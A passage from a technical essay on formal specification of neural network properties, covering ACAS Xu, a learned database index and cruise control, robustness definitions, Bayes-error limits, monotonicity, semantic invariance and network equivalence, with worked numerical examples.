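The constraints come from physics and the equipment, but the remaining numbers are less well founded. The benchmark's proposers admit that their changes to the load do not exactly match physical laws. They adjusted the size of these changes and the threshold according to whether a simple automated search could easily find a counterexample. That is a sensible way to create a difficult test for verifiers, but an operator who wanted to rely on such a proof would need a threshold based on how much imbalance the grid can tolerate.

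### Bounded error in a database

A database uses an index to find records. In a learned index, a neural network predicts a record's position from its key, such as a customer number. Suppose the network predicts position 5,000, and a proof guarantees that its predictions are never off by more than 100 places. The database then needs to search only positions 4,900 to 5,100. If the guarantee fails for even one key, the search could miss an existing record.

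The VNN-COMP benchmark for such networks expresses the bound as pairs of input and output intervals. Every key in an input interval must produce a position in the paired output interval. Other networks estimate how many records a query will return, and a database uses the estimate to plan its work. This estimate must also stay within a fixed distance of the true number. The same benchmark includes networks that choose the picture quality for streaming video.

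The database properties are safety properties only in Albarghouthi's broad sense, that a program never reaches a bad state. A database that overlooks a customer is unlikely to hurt anyone. Their advantage over most properties of perception networks is that the correct position of every stored record is known, so the error can be defined against the stored data, as it can against the ACAS Xu table.

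However, the proofs cover a replacement for the original learned index, not the original itself. The original uses several networks in a tree, where the output of one decides which network to run next. Most verifiers cannot handle this switching, so the benchmark instead uses one larger network trained to do the whole job.

### Braking and accelerating

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at the speed its driver has set, but slows it down when it gets too close to the car in front. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, trained networks to imitate an existing controller of this kind. Each network takes the car's own speed, the relative speed of the car in front, and the distance between them, and returns an acceleration in metres per second squared. They checked three properties:

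- **OutBounds:** for every input in the permitted ranges, the acceleration is between −3 and 1.
- **Near0:** when the car in front is too close, the acceleration is not positive.
- **Far0:** when the car in front is far enough away, the acceleration is not negative.

OutBounds held for all three network designs tested. Near0 and Far0 both failed for all three when a single distance separated "too close" from "far enough". Both properties apply at exactly that distance, and since one forbids positive acceleration and the other forbids negative acceleration, the network must return exactly 0 there. A trained network is very unlikely to do this at every point of the boundary.

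Demarchi and colleagues therefore added a tolerance of 20 metres on each side, leaving a 40-metre band where neither property applies. Exact checks then proved Far0 for the smallest network and Near0 for the one with the most layers, but no network satisfied both.

A more serious problem is that the definition of "too close" is inconsistent. Demarchi and colleagues describe the controller's minimum safe distance as the car's own speed multiplied by a time gap, such as 1.5 seconds, but their formulas for Near0 and Far0 use the relative speed. If a car travels at 30 metres per second, 30 metres behind another car at the same speed, its own speed gives a safe distance of 45 metres, plus a margin of 5, so it is too close. The relative speed is 0, so the printed formula leaves only the 5-metre margin. Even with the 20-metre tolerance, the car then counts as far enough away, and Far0 forbids it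 to brake.

This may be only a misprint. But if the tool checked the formulas as printed, then when it proved Far0 for the smallest network, it proved that the car would not brake while following dangerously closely. The proof would be correct, and an engineer who read only "Far0: true" would have no reason to suspect a problem. A test drive or a single worked example like this one would expose the error.

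### What these properties have in common

In all four applications, the precondition describes a situation that a specialist can picture, such as an intruder on the left or a particular load on the grid. A specialist who knows nothing about neural networks can therefore object that warnings should start farther away than 1,500 feet, or that a safe distance should depend on the car's own speed. They could not criticize a condition on thousands of pixel values in this way.

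The postconditions also have reasons behind them. An intruder on the left is a reason to turn right, and a line's thermal limit reflects how much power it can carry. When a verifier finds a counterexample, these reasons help people judge how serious it is. Because of them, people could dismiss the violations of property 2 as harmless, whereas the violation of property 8 meant the network needed retraining.

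Application-specific properties are useless outside their task, and even a system that does a similar job may need new ones. For example, VerticalCAS, a simplified model of the ACAS X version for manned aircraft, advises pilots to climb or descend, so the properties about left and right turns don't apply to it.

### What a short list leaves out

A list of selected situations also leaves most others unexamined. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of nine control tasks whose properties must hold in every state within set bounds. The benchmark's proposers contrast it with ACAS Xu, which covers only part of the state space. ACAS Xu's Property 7 is an exception, but it applies to only one of the 45 networks.

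Properties 3 and 4 cover very little of the input space, whose full range is given in Property 7. Property 3 covers 300 of the 60,760 feet of distance, about 2% of the possible directions, less than 1% of the headings, and a fifth of the range of each speed. Multiplied together, these fractions come to about one part in 40 million of the input space. Property 4 has no volume because it requires the intruder's heading to be exactly 0, which excludes even a heading of a thousandth of a radian.

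Five of the ten properties apply to the network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and no time is left until loss of vertical separation. Together, they cover about 0.07% of that network's input space. Volume is a crude measure, since many input combinations may rarely occur in flight and a small region can contain the most dangerous encounters. It matters more whether the properties cover those encounters.

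Property 3 suggests that satisfying the ten properties doesn't ensure a timely warning. Its two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at a distance of 1,800 feet they are less than a second from meeting. Even a strong turn would change the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. None of the ten properties forbids "clear of conflict" against the same intruder ten seconds earlier, when a turn could still help, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give no warning until the last second.

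Property 3 applies only when the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians. This covers intruders whose course deviates slightly to one side of exactly head-on, but excludes the equally dangerous mirror-image courses, which have headings between −π and −3.10. Similarly, property 5 covers an intruder on the left, but no property requires the same network to turn left for an intruder on the right. The networks may still behave safely in these situations, but the proofs do not address them.

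Katz and colleagues did not claim their list was complete. They wanted to show that a verifier could handle realistic networks and properties, and proposed combining their method with other work to establish that following the advice avoids collisions. Adding properties would close particular gaps, and the mirror images would be easy to include. But a longer list would still cover every dangerous case only if someone had thought of them all.

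Engineers can instead derive the dangerous cases from how aircraft move. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, describe one such property, safeability. If a collision is still avoidable, the system must never give advice after which no later advice could prevent it. For each possible piece of advice, engineers can calculate the region of inputs where it would have this effect. The property forbids the advice throughout that region, including in situations nobody thought to list.

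This property is hard to satisfy. Mell and colleagues report that earlier researchers found thousands of counterexamples when they checked it on networks for VerticalCAS. In their experiments, an ordinary network agreed with the VerticalCAS advice table on 96.87% of inputs but gave forbidden advice on 0.22%. They also built a network that cannot violate the property. It blends the outputs of several smaller predictors, giving no weight to any that might violate a constraint on the current input. This network agreed with the table on 96.69% of inputs and gave no forbidden advice.

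Safeability also depends on assumptions, because its regions come from a simplified model of flight. In this model, a near-collision means that the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when they lose horizontal separation. Mell and colleagues simplified the regions further to make their construction work, so the regions forbid more than safety requires. An engineer reviewing such a property no longer has to check whether the list includes every dangerous encounter, but does have to check whether real aircraft climb, descend and respond to advice as the model assumes.

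## Should every neural network be robust to small changes in its input?

Unlike the ACAS Xu rules, robustness could be required of every network. Few people would disagree with its basic idea, that a change too small to matter should not change the output. But no classifier that uses more than one class can satisfy the strictest version of the property, and the weaker versions still depend on the task.

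### Adversarial examples

Interest in robustness grew out of a discovery that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2014. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the discovery was that changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can change the class that even a very accurate network assigns to it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and it can also be text. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) mentions spam filters that may let a message through once the sender removes a single unimportant word, such as "just".

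Adversarial examples rarely turn up by chance. Suppose a score adds up 784 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 784 × 0.001, or about 0.78. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. Real networks are not linear, but attacks on them also combine many small changes that push the output in the same direction. A common attack, projected gradient descent, calculates how the network's error responds to each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this while staying within a permitted distance of the original picture.

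In *Property-driven Training*, Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues (2021) also tried random changes on networks that classify clothing and traffic signs. The outputs were acceptable for 100% of the randomly altered pictures under one definition of robustness, and for more than 98% under another. They consider these figures deceptively high because random sampling misses the harder adversarial examples. They also cite an earlier digit classifier that was 99% accurate but was not robust around any image in its data set.

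*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) credits the 2014 discovery with prompting researchers to build neural network verifiers. It adds that most verification work has concentrated on robustness, partly because other specifications are hard to write. A robustness property needs only a data point and a distance, so a data set of 60,000 labelled digits supplies 60,000 properties without anyone having to define what each digit looks like.

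### Four definitions of local robustness

Researchers measure the distance ‖x − x₀‖ between two inputs in several ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single input number. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every pixel of a 784-pixel picture changes by 0.1, the L∞ distance is 0.1 and the L2 distance is 2.8.

Casadio and colleagues noticed that "robustness" refers to different properties depending on the training method, and they distinguish four. In the table, x₀ is the given input, k is its correct class, and f(x)ₖ is the network's score for that class.

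| Definition | Requirement for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε |
|---|---|
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖ |
| Classification robustness | class k has the largest score in f(x) |
| Approximate classification robustness | f(x)ₖ ≥ η |

Standard robustness sets a fixed limit δ on how far the output may move. Lipschitz robustness makes the limit proportional to the change in the input, so a tiny change can have only a tiny effect. Classification robustness constrains only the label. Its approximate version constrains the score instead, because training adjusts a network by following slopes, and "which score is largest" has no useful slope.

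Casadio and colleagues first write the standard and Lipschitz versions with the target output from the training data in place of f(x₀), but then argue for f(x₀) because a network whose output is steady but wrong around x₀ has a problem with accuracy, not robustness. The choice matters even more for the Lipschitz version, because its right-hand side is 0 at x = x₀, so using the target would require the network to reproduce it exactly.

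Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If x is within ε of x₀, then L‖x − x₀‖ is at most Lε, so standard robustness holds with δ = Lε. The reverse implication does not hold. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 0.05 within a distance of 0.0001 from x₀ and then stays there. The network satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0.05, but Lipschitz robustness only if L is at least 500.

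Approximate classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is greater than 0.5 and the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, because no other class can then have a higher probability. With η = 0.4 the implication fails, since class k could have 0.45 and another class 0.5. It also fails when the outputs are not probabilities. The networks that Casadio and colleagues trained output scores between −100 and 100, because verifiers such as Marabou could not handle the function that usually turns scores into probabilities. In such a network, class k could score 0.52 while another class scores 60.

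Neither standard nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an unclear handwritten digit to which a network gives a 51% chance of being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the label becomes 9, classification robustness fails, although the output has hardly moved. If a small change raises it to 91%, classification robustness holds because the label stays the same, but the 40-point jump violates standard robustness for any reasonable δ. They think the first change should be acceptable and the second should not. The two definitions agree when the picture is clear. If the network starts at 85%, a fall to 83% satisfies both, and a fall to 45% that changes the label violates both.

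This agreement arises because the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2δ if no score can move by more than δ. If the leading score is more than 2δ ahead of all the others, standard robustness therefore also guarantees that the label won't change.

The definition of robustness used in training also affects which attacks a network withstands. In experiments by Casadio and colleagues, a network trained for Lipschitz robustness withstood attacks on both Lipschitz and standard robustness better than one trained for standard robustness. Training for approximate classification robustness did not help against attacks on standard robustness. A claim that a network is robust is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

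### A worked example

Suppose a network computes the score 2a − b from inputs a and b and answers "yes" when the score is positive. When both inputs are 1, the score is 1, so the answer is "yes". If each input may change by at most ε, the score changes by at most 3ε, because 2a changes by at most 2ε and b by at most ε. The answer therefore stays "yes" for every ε below 1/3.

This bound is exact. At ε = 1/3, an attacker can lower a to 2/3 and raise b to 4/3, which makes the score 0. With a slightly larger ε, the attacker can change the answer to "no". The radius depends on how distance is measured. In Euclidean distance, the score changes by at most √5 times the size of the input change, so the answer is safe up to about 0.447. The radius also depends on the point. At (1, 1.9), the score is 0.1, and the answer is safe only for ε below about 0.033.

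In general, a safe radius is the score's distance from zero divided by the largest factor by which a change in the input can change the score. This factor is the Lipschitz constant, which is 3 here for the L∞ distance. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko derived formal guarantees of this kind, which give each input its own lower bound on the change an attacker would need. In a ReLU network the slope varies between inputs, so the calculation must use the steepest slope nearby. If a tool overestimates that slope, it reports a smaller safe radius than the true one.

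A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make labels robust. Dividing the score by 3 reduces the constant from 3 to 1, but it also reduces the score at (1, 1) from 1 to 1/3, so the safe radius is still 1/3 and every label stays the same.

### Why a classifier cannot be robust everywhere

Local robustness applies only near chosen inputs. The obvious global version requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same label. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that this forces the network to give every input the same label.

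To prove it, suppose a classifier labels some input p "7" and another input q "1", and walk from p to q in steps no longer than ε. The label starts as 7 and ends as 1, so it must change at some step. The inputs before and after that step are within ε of each other but have different labels, which violates the property.

Any two 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures differ by at most 1 in each pixel. If each step can change every pixel by up to 0.1 (an L∞ distance of ε = 0.1), a walk of ten steps can turn any picture into any other. A smaller ε requires more steps. The same argument works in every connected input space, roughly one that isn't split into separate pieces, because steps of any size, however small, can link any two inputs.

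The argument fails if the inputs fall into separate groups, with one class in each and gaps wider than ε between them. Realistic pictures may be like this, since nobody would write the half-faded mixtures of a 7 and a 1 on the walk. Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that the network will never receive in normal operation. But in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the realistic inputs. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples, so the requirement becomes local robustness again.

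The impossibility affects only inputs near the decision boundary, where the correct class changes. *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* proves that for any way of dividing inputs into classes, and any ε above 0, some network correctly classifies every point at least ε from that boundary. The theorem does not provide a way to find such a network by training.

### Global properties that a classifier can satisfy

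A workable global property has to let labels change somewhere. Boetius and Leue formalise one option, which restricts the scores instead. If two inputs differ by at most ε, the score for each class may differ by at most δ. On the walk from the 7 to the 1, the score for 7 can then fall gradually while the score for 1 rises, and the label changes where they cross.

A global Lipschitz bound is similar, but requires the outputs for any two inputs to differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. The score 2a − b satisfies this with K = 3, even though its sign changes along the line b = 2a. Developers can build the bound into a network. For example, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. No such layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so a chain of them can't either, and the whole network satisfies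 the bound with K = 1 regardless of its learned parameters.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) instead adds a penalty whenever a training example and a randomly altered copy violate a chosen bound. This takes relatively little computation, but a penalty of zero shows only that the bound holds for the pairs compared during training, not for every neighbour. A heavier penalty can also reduce accuracy.

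Another repair uses a confidence threshold. Cordeiro and colleagues describe confidence-based robustness, which permits non-robust behaviour only close to the decision boundary. One way to write it is:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, if the network's confidence at x is at least κ, then x and x′ have the same label.

On the walk, the confidence must fall below κ before the label changes. If we treat the size of the score 2a − b as the network's confidence, a threshold just above 3ε is enough for the property to hold. With ε = 0.1, every point whose score is above 0.3 or below −0.3 keeps its label. But a network that never reaches the threshold also satisfies the property, so a proof is useful only if the network is usually confident on real inputs.

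Boetius and Leue also adopt from earlier work an extra output, ⊥, which the network uses to abstain. Two inputs within ε of each other must then have the same label unless the network abstains on at least one of them. The labels on the walk could be 7, 7, 7, ⊥, ⊥, 1, 1, provided that the last 7 and the first 1 are more than ε apart. This version suits networks that may receive pure noise, since they can abstain on it.

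Here too, a network that abstains on every input satisfies the property but is useless. The property also allows a network to label a picture 7 and abstain on a neighbouring picture, so an attacker may still be able to replace a correct answer with no answer. This may not matter much in a photo album, but a car needs a safe way to continue when its camera network abstains.

### Choosing ε and the distance

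Every definition so far leaves open the choice of ε and the distance measure, and both choices depend on the network's task. In the ACAS Xu networks, for example, some inputs are in feet and others in radians. If every input may change by 0.1 in its own unit, the distance to the other aircraft changes by about an inch, while its direction changes by almost 6 degrees. Scaling each input by its range does not solve the problem, because a 1% change is then about 608 feet of distance and 3.6 degrees of direction, and neither number reflects how accurate the aircraft's sensors are.

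The advice also should not always stay the same. A right turn may be the correct advice when an intruder is slightly to the left, and a left turn when it is slightly to the right, so the advice has to change somewhere between those positions. Requiring classification robustness around an input at that point would be a mistake, however small ε is.

The usual distances are a poor measure of similarity between pictures. Moving a white digit on a black background sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white. This is the largest change possible in L∞ distance, although a reader would hardly notice it. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge the problem but explain that more natural distances are harder to verify. As of 2021, complete verifiers could handle L1 distance (the sum of all changes) and L∞ distance, but Euclidean distance generally required incomplete methods, and very few tools could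 handle rotations. Researchers may therefore choose a distance that their tools support even if another would suit the task better.

The best answer to this objection is to derive ε from something measurable. Daggitt and colleagues model a car on a road 6 units wide whose position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units, so 0.25 is a well-founded ε for a network that reads this sensor. For a spam filter, ε could be the number of words a sender can change without spoiling the message. Such a basis is harder to find for photographs. A common choice is 2/255, or two steps on the scale of 256 brightness levels, and its main justification is that people cannot see the difference.

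### Networks that ignore changes that matter

Jacobsen et al. and Tramèr et al. described the opposite fault, excessive invariance, in which a network's output stays the same even though a small change to the input has altered the correct answer. In the extreme case, a network gives the same output for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless.

A less extreme case arises when the distance does not match what people see. Suppose turning nine black pixels white closes the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 and makes it a 9. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is 3. Faint noise that changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.11 has a distance of about 3.1. If we choose ε = 3.1 to cover the noise, classification robustness around the 4 also requires the network to mislabel the 9 as a 4.

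L∞ distance has the same problem when ε is large. At ε = 0.5, a uniformly mid-grey picture is within ε of every picture, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. No network can then satisfy classification robustness around both a 7 and a 1, because it would have to give the grey picture both labels.

These examples support choosing a smaller ε or a better distance rather than abandoning robustness, but nothing in the definition shows when the neighbourhood is too large. Testing would at least reveal the contradiction created by the grey picture, since no network could pass at both digits. The problem with the 4 and the 9 would go unnoticed unless someone happened to check a 9 of that shape.

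A stricter definition would remove the fault. Zhang and Sun consider one in which a network is robust at an input only if it gives each neighbour its own correct label. They estimated how often networks met this definition by sampling neighbours. For a classifier of clothing pictures, the share of robust inputs fell from 73.78% under the usual definition to 41.66%, and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 60.12% to 54.26%. On an artificial data set whose two classes overlap, it fell from 84.24% to almost zero, because a large enough sample of neighbours nearly always includes some that the network gets wrong. People also rarely know the correct label of every neighbour, so the usual definition applies the label of x₀ to all of them.

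It is easier to combine robustness with properties that require the output to change. For example, property 5 of the ACAS Xu networks requires the network to advise turning away from an intruder on the left. The matching property for an intruder on the right is missing, but the two together would rule out any network that gives the same advice everywhere.

### When classes overlap

Even with a well-chosen distance, full robustness may be impossible because some inputs can belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun show a photograph that looks like a cat but could also be a dog seen from behind. If 30% of such photographs show dogs, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of these unavoidable errors over all inputs, and no classifier can have a lower error rate.

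Robustness can add further unavoidable errors, even if every input has a definite class. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with those below 0.5 in class A and the rest in class B. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 is always right. Now suppose a classifier must be both right and robust with ε = 0.05. Each input between 0.4 and 0.5 can be paired with the one that is 0.1 larger, which belongs to the other class. The point halfway between them is within 0.05 of both but can have only one label, so the classifier fails the requirement for at least one input in each pair. These pairs cover a fifth of all inputs, so the classifier fails on at least a tenth. The best robust accuracy is therefore 90%, although the best ordinary accuracy is 100%.

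For the general case, Zhang and Sun blur the distribution of each class by spreading every example evenly over its ε-neighbourhood. They prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. Robust accuracy counts only the examples whose whole neighbourhood a classifier labels correctly, so it cannot exceed the best accuracy on the blurred data. On one artificial data set, blurring raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%.

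They also calculated limits for certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the correct label holds throughout the neighbourhood. On Moons, an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents, the limit was 85.72% at ε = 0.15, and a network trained for robustness reached 84.24%. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 67.49% at an L∞ distance of 2/255. The best methods reached 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023, so if the limit is right, little improvement remains possible.

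The CIFAR-10 figure is much less certain than the one for Moons, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, whereas formulas define the Moons distribution exactly. Zhang and Sun estimated the CIFAR-10 distribution from the available pictures. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and estimates in that many dimensions are rough. In reply to the objection that real data sets are well separated, they point out that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

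This reply shows that some pictures are ambiguous, but ambiguity already counts towards the ordinary Bayes error, which Zhang and Sun put at no more than 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and the clothing pictures. Most of the remaining gap must come from the blurring. As in the pairing argument, two clear photographs of different classes can create a conflict over the label only if their neighbourhoods meet, which at this ε means that they differ by at most 4/255 in every colour value. Two such photographs would look almost identical. These pairs may be more common among all possible photographs than in the data set, but disagreement between annotators is not evidence of that.

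The general relationship is better established than the figure. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that the lowest possible robust error rises as the distributions of two classes get closer.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Training for robustness can also reduce accuracy for reasons other than overlapping classes. In experiments by Casadio and colleagues, adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst altered pictures that an attack can find, reduced accuracy on traffic signs from 92.4% to 83.5%. Training with a Lipschitz constraint raised it slightly, to 93.1%, but lowered accuracy on clothing from 88.2% to 86.6%. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the method and the data. Training for provable robustness can reduce accuracy far more. Zhang and Sun report that the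 best accuracy it achieves on CIFAR-10 is typically about half that of ordinary training.

Some researchers had concluded from such losses that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be inevitable for many tasks. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) questions this, suggesting that networks could achieve both if developers combined local Lipschitz constraints with techniques that improve performance on new data, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

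Even when a robust classifier exists, there may be too little data to learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that for any number of training examples, there are tasks in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and an accurate, robust one exists but cannot be learned from that many examples. In these tasks, the sign of one input number always reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can use that sign, but a small change can reverse it, so a robust classifier has to use the other inputs. Those determine the label through an arbitrary rule, and a limited set of examples reveals only part of it. The proof uses artificial tasks, so it shows that robustness can require much more data, but not that it does for photographs.

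*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far the decision regions of the best robust classifier can lie from those of the best ordinary one. The bound applies to tasks with two classes and classifiers flexible enough to represent any boundary. The distance is at most proportional to ε if the ordinary boundary is regular enough, and to √ε otherwise, so it goes to zero as ε does.

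This is compatible with the limits that Zhang and Sun derive, because the two results measure different things. In the example with inputs between 0 and 1, a classifier with its boundary at 0.5 achieves the best robust accuracy, so the boundary need not move. A tenth of the inputs still fail the robustness requirement. Requiring robustness at every input is therefore unreasonable in such a task, but it does not have to make the network's answers worse.

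### Mistakes that do no harm

A failure of robustness may also have no consequences. Seshia and colleagues argue that the importance of an adversarial example depends on its effect on the system around the network. If a driving system brakes for buses and lorries alike, a small change that turns one label into the other matters little. Turning "lorry" into "open road" could kill someone, but both changes violate classification robustness equally. Seshia and colleagues would rather define similarity between inputs by what is in the scene, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, than by pixels.

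Sometimes only one kind of error matters. Spammers try to make spam look like normal mail, but nobody gains by making normal mail look like spam. AIhub's *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (2023) describes networks that guarantee robustness only for the sensitive class, here spam, while staying accurate on everything else. These networks convert the input into features and compute a score that is a convex function of those features, meaning its graph never falls below any of its tangents.

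Convexity makes the guarantee easy to calculate. Suppose a positive score means spam, and a message has a score of 2, with a steepest slope of 4 at that point. A convex function never lies below its tangent, and this tangent stays positive until a distance of 0.5, so every message whose features are less than 0.5 away also counts as spam. The tangent gives no such guarantee for negative scores, because a convex function can rise much faster than its tangent. The method therefore protects only the spam class, which is enough for a spam filter.

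Other tasks allow similar adjustments. A photo search that shows five suggested labels may only need the right label to stay among the five. For the Collins bearing network, an estimate of remaining life that is too high could leave a worn bearing in service, while one that is too low leads to early maintenance. An engineer could therefore set a tighter limit on how far a small input change may raise the estimate than on how far it may lower it. The same kind of property can express fairness if two applicants count as close when they differ only in an attribute such as sex.

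Developers can make these adjustments only if they know how people will use the network, and they do not always know this. A company that sells an image classifier may not know whether a customer will use it to sort holiday photographs or to steer a vehicle. Local robustness around typical pictures, with a small ε, is then a sensible default, because it protects against errors whose consequences nobody can yet estimate. Once the network has a definite use, its engineers can replace the default with a property that covers the input changes that sensors or attackers can produce and the errors that would do harm.

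## Which properties have a general form but need the application to complete them?

Some properties are more general than the ACAS Xu rules but depend more on the application than robustness does. Monotonicity, for example, has the same form for loans and bearings, but the application determines whether the output should rise or fall as an input increases. Semantic invariance, consistency, the equivalence of two networks and fairness also need details from the application. Most of these properties compare two or more runs, so an ordinary verifier can check them only after some preparation.

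### Monotonicity

Seshia and colleagues write monotonicity as

for all x and x′, if x ⪯ x′, then f(x) ⪯ f(x′).

The symbol ⪯ stands for an order, and the application must supply one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a loan network, applicant x′ ranks at or above applicant x if x′ earns at least as much and is otherwise identical, and approval ranks above refusal. Such an order can be partial, which means it leaves some pairs unranked. If one applicant earns more than another but also owes more, the property places no requirement on the two decisions.

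The condition "otherwise identical" is easy to omit when writing monotonicity as a formula. When Boetius and Leue define monotonicity in one input, their precondition compares only that input and lets all the others differ. Applied to loans, their definition would require a bankrupt applicant who earns £30,001 to score at least as well as someone who earns £30,000 and has no debts. If two applicants have equal incomes, the requirement applies in both directions, so their scores must be equal. Only a network that ignores everything except income can therefore satisfy the formula as printed. Requiring both applicants to have the same values for all other inputs fixes the formula.

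In some tasks, the direction of monotonicity follows from logic. The database benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe includes networks that estimate how many records a query will return, and it requires a larger output for a larger input. This is because a search for customers aged 30 to 50 cannot return fewer records than a search for customers aged 30 to 40. Other inputs have no single correct direction. For example, the risk of an operation can fall as a patient's weight rises from very low to normal, then rise as the weight goes higher. A doctor could still specify monotonicity for each range, but would have to say where one ends and the other begins.

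### Semantic invariance

Semantic invariance requires the output to stay the same when a change to the input does not alter its meaning. Seshia and colleagues divide the inputs into classes X₁, X₂ and so on, whose members mean the same thing for the task, and require that

for all x and x′ in the same class, f(x) = f(x′).

The application determines which transformations preserve an image's class. Mirroring a picture of a cat still gives a picture of a cat, but mirroring a "turn left" sign turns it into a "turn right" sign. A network that classifies satellite photographs should probably ignore any rotation, whereas one that classifies handwritten digits has to distinguish a 6 from a 9, which looks like a 6 rotated by 180 degrees.

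The digits also show a problem with dividing inputs into classes. Rotating a 6 by one degree does not change its meaning, so the original and rotated pictures belong in the same class. The same reasoning applies to each further degree, and after 180 degrees the 6 has become a 9. Both digits are therefore in one class, and the property requires the network to give them the same label. The same argument rules out global robustness of labels. A usable version has to limit the total change from a given input, for example to rotations of at most 20 degrees from an upright 6.

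The competition benchmark MetaRoom takes this approach with the camera of an indoor robot. The label of an object must stay the same while the camera shifts along one axis or turns about another. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties and found counterexamples for 6. However, the examples in the benchmark's description are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. These movements are far smaller than the vibration of any moving robot, so these proofs give little evidence of how the network performs in use.

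With text, it is harder to know which changes preserve meaning. The safeNLP benchmark contains two small networks that could screen messages to a chatbot, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. Its creators produced variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rewrite the sentence. They required the network to give the same answer throughout a region containing all the variants. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. Someone should read the variants before blaming the network for a failure, because if a variant changed the meaning, the property is wrong.

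### Consistency

A consistency property requires a network's outputs to respect some fact about the world. Albarghouthi's example of stacked objects becomes

for every picture x, the network does not report "A on B", "B on C" and "C on A" together.

The general form is "the outputs never contradict fact F", and the application supplies F. Someone needs to check that F holds for the task, even when it looks like plain geometry. Albarghouthi treats the impossibility of a circular stack as a basic fact about the world, and it holds for crates in a warehouse. It fails for the four flaps of a cardboard box, which people often close by tucking each flap over one neighbour and under the other, so that every flap lies on top of the next in a circle. A network that inspects parcels would be right to report this arrangement.

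His other example, a network that tracks footballers, needs numbers as well. If p(x) is the position that the network reports for a player in frame x, the requirement is

for all consecutive frames x and x′, the distance between p(x) and p(x′) is at most s × t,

where s is the highest speed a player can reach and t is the time between frames. At 10 metres per second and 25 frames per second, the limit is 0.4 metres. A real specification would add a margin for measurement error.

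"Consecutive" is difficult to define. A verifier needs a precondition that picks out the pairs of pictures that could follow each other in a real video. If the precondition admits every pair, the network's estimates of the player's position must all lie within 0.4 metres of each other, whatever pictures it receives. If it admits only pairs whose pixels barely differ, it excludes frames from fast camera pans, which may be where tracking goes wrong.

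### Equivalence of two networks

For a network f and a smaller or faster replacement g, equivalence requires that

for every x in X, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ.

If δ is 0 and X contains every input, f and g compute the same function, even though their constants may differ. For example, 2 × max(0, x + 0.5) gives the same result as max(0, 2x + 1) for every x. Compression rarely preserves the function exactly. If it turned max(0, 2x + 1) into max(0, 1.9x + 1), the outputs would differ by at most 0.1 for inputs between 0 and 1, but by 10 at x = 100. Whether the replacement is good enough depends on which inputs will occur and how large an error is acceptable for the task. For a classifier, it may be enough that both networks output the same label.

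Two networks that compute the same function have the same properties, but those properties may be much harder to verify for one network than for the other. Each problem in the Relusplitter benchmark keeps a property from an older benchmark but replaces the network with an equivalent one that is harder to verify. The changes target ReLUs that are always on or always off for the inputs in question, since a verifier does not have to consider two cases for these. Suppose a ReLU receives a number z that is always between 1 and 2, so it outputs z. The expression 1.5 + max(0, z − 1.5) − max(0, 1.5 − z) also equals z, but it contains two ReLUs that both switch within the range. Two tools still solved all 120 of the benchmark's problems in 2026, while several others solved fewer than half.

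A developer can also check every version of a network that rounding might produce, rather than comparing two particular networks. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) does this by letting the constants in one layer of a digit classifier vary within the rounding error and checking that the label stays correct. With an error of 0.2% of the layer's range of values, which corresponds to storing each constant in 8 bits, the method proved that the label stays correct for 69 of 100 test pictures in one layer, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The answer for the other 31 pictures is unknown because the method overestimates the range of possible outputs. The comparison also rounds only one layer at a time, whereas a developer who compresses a network normally rounds all of them.

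### Fairness between individuals

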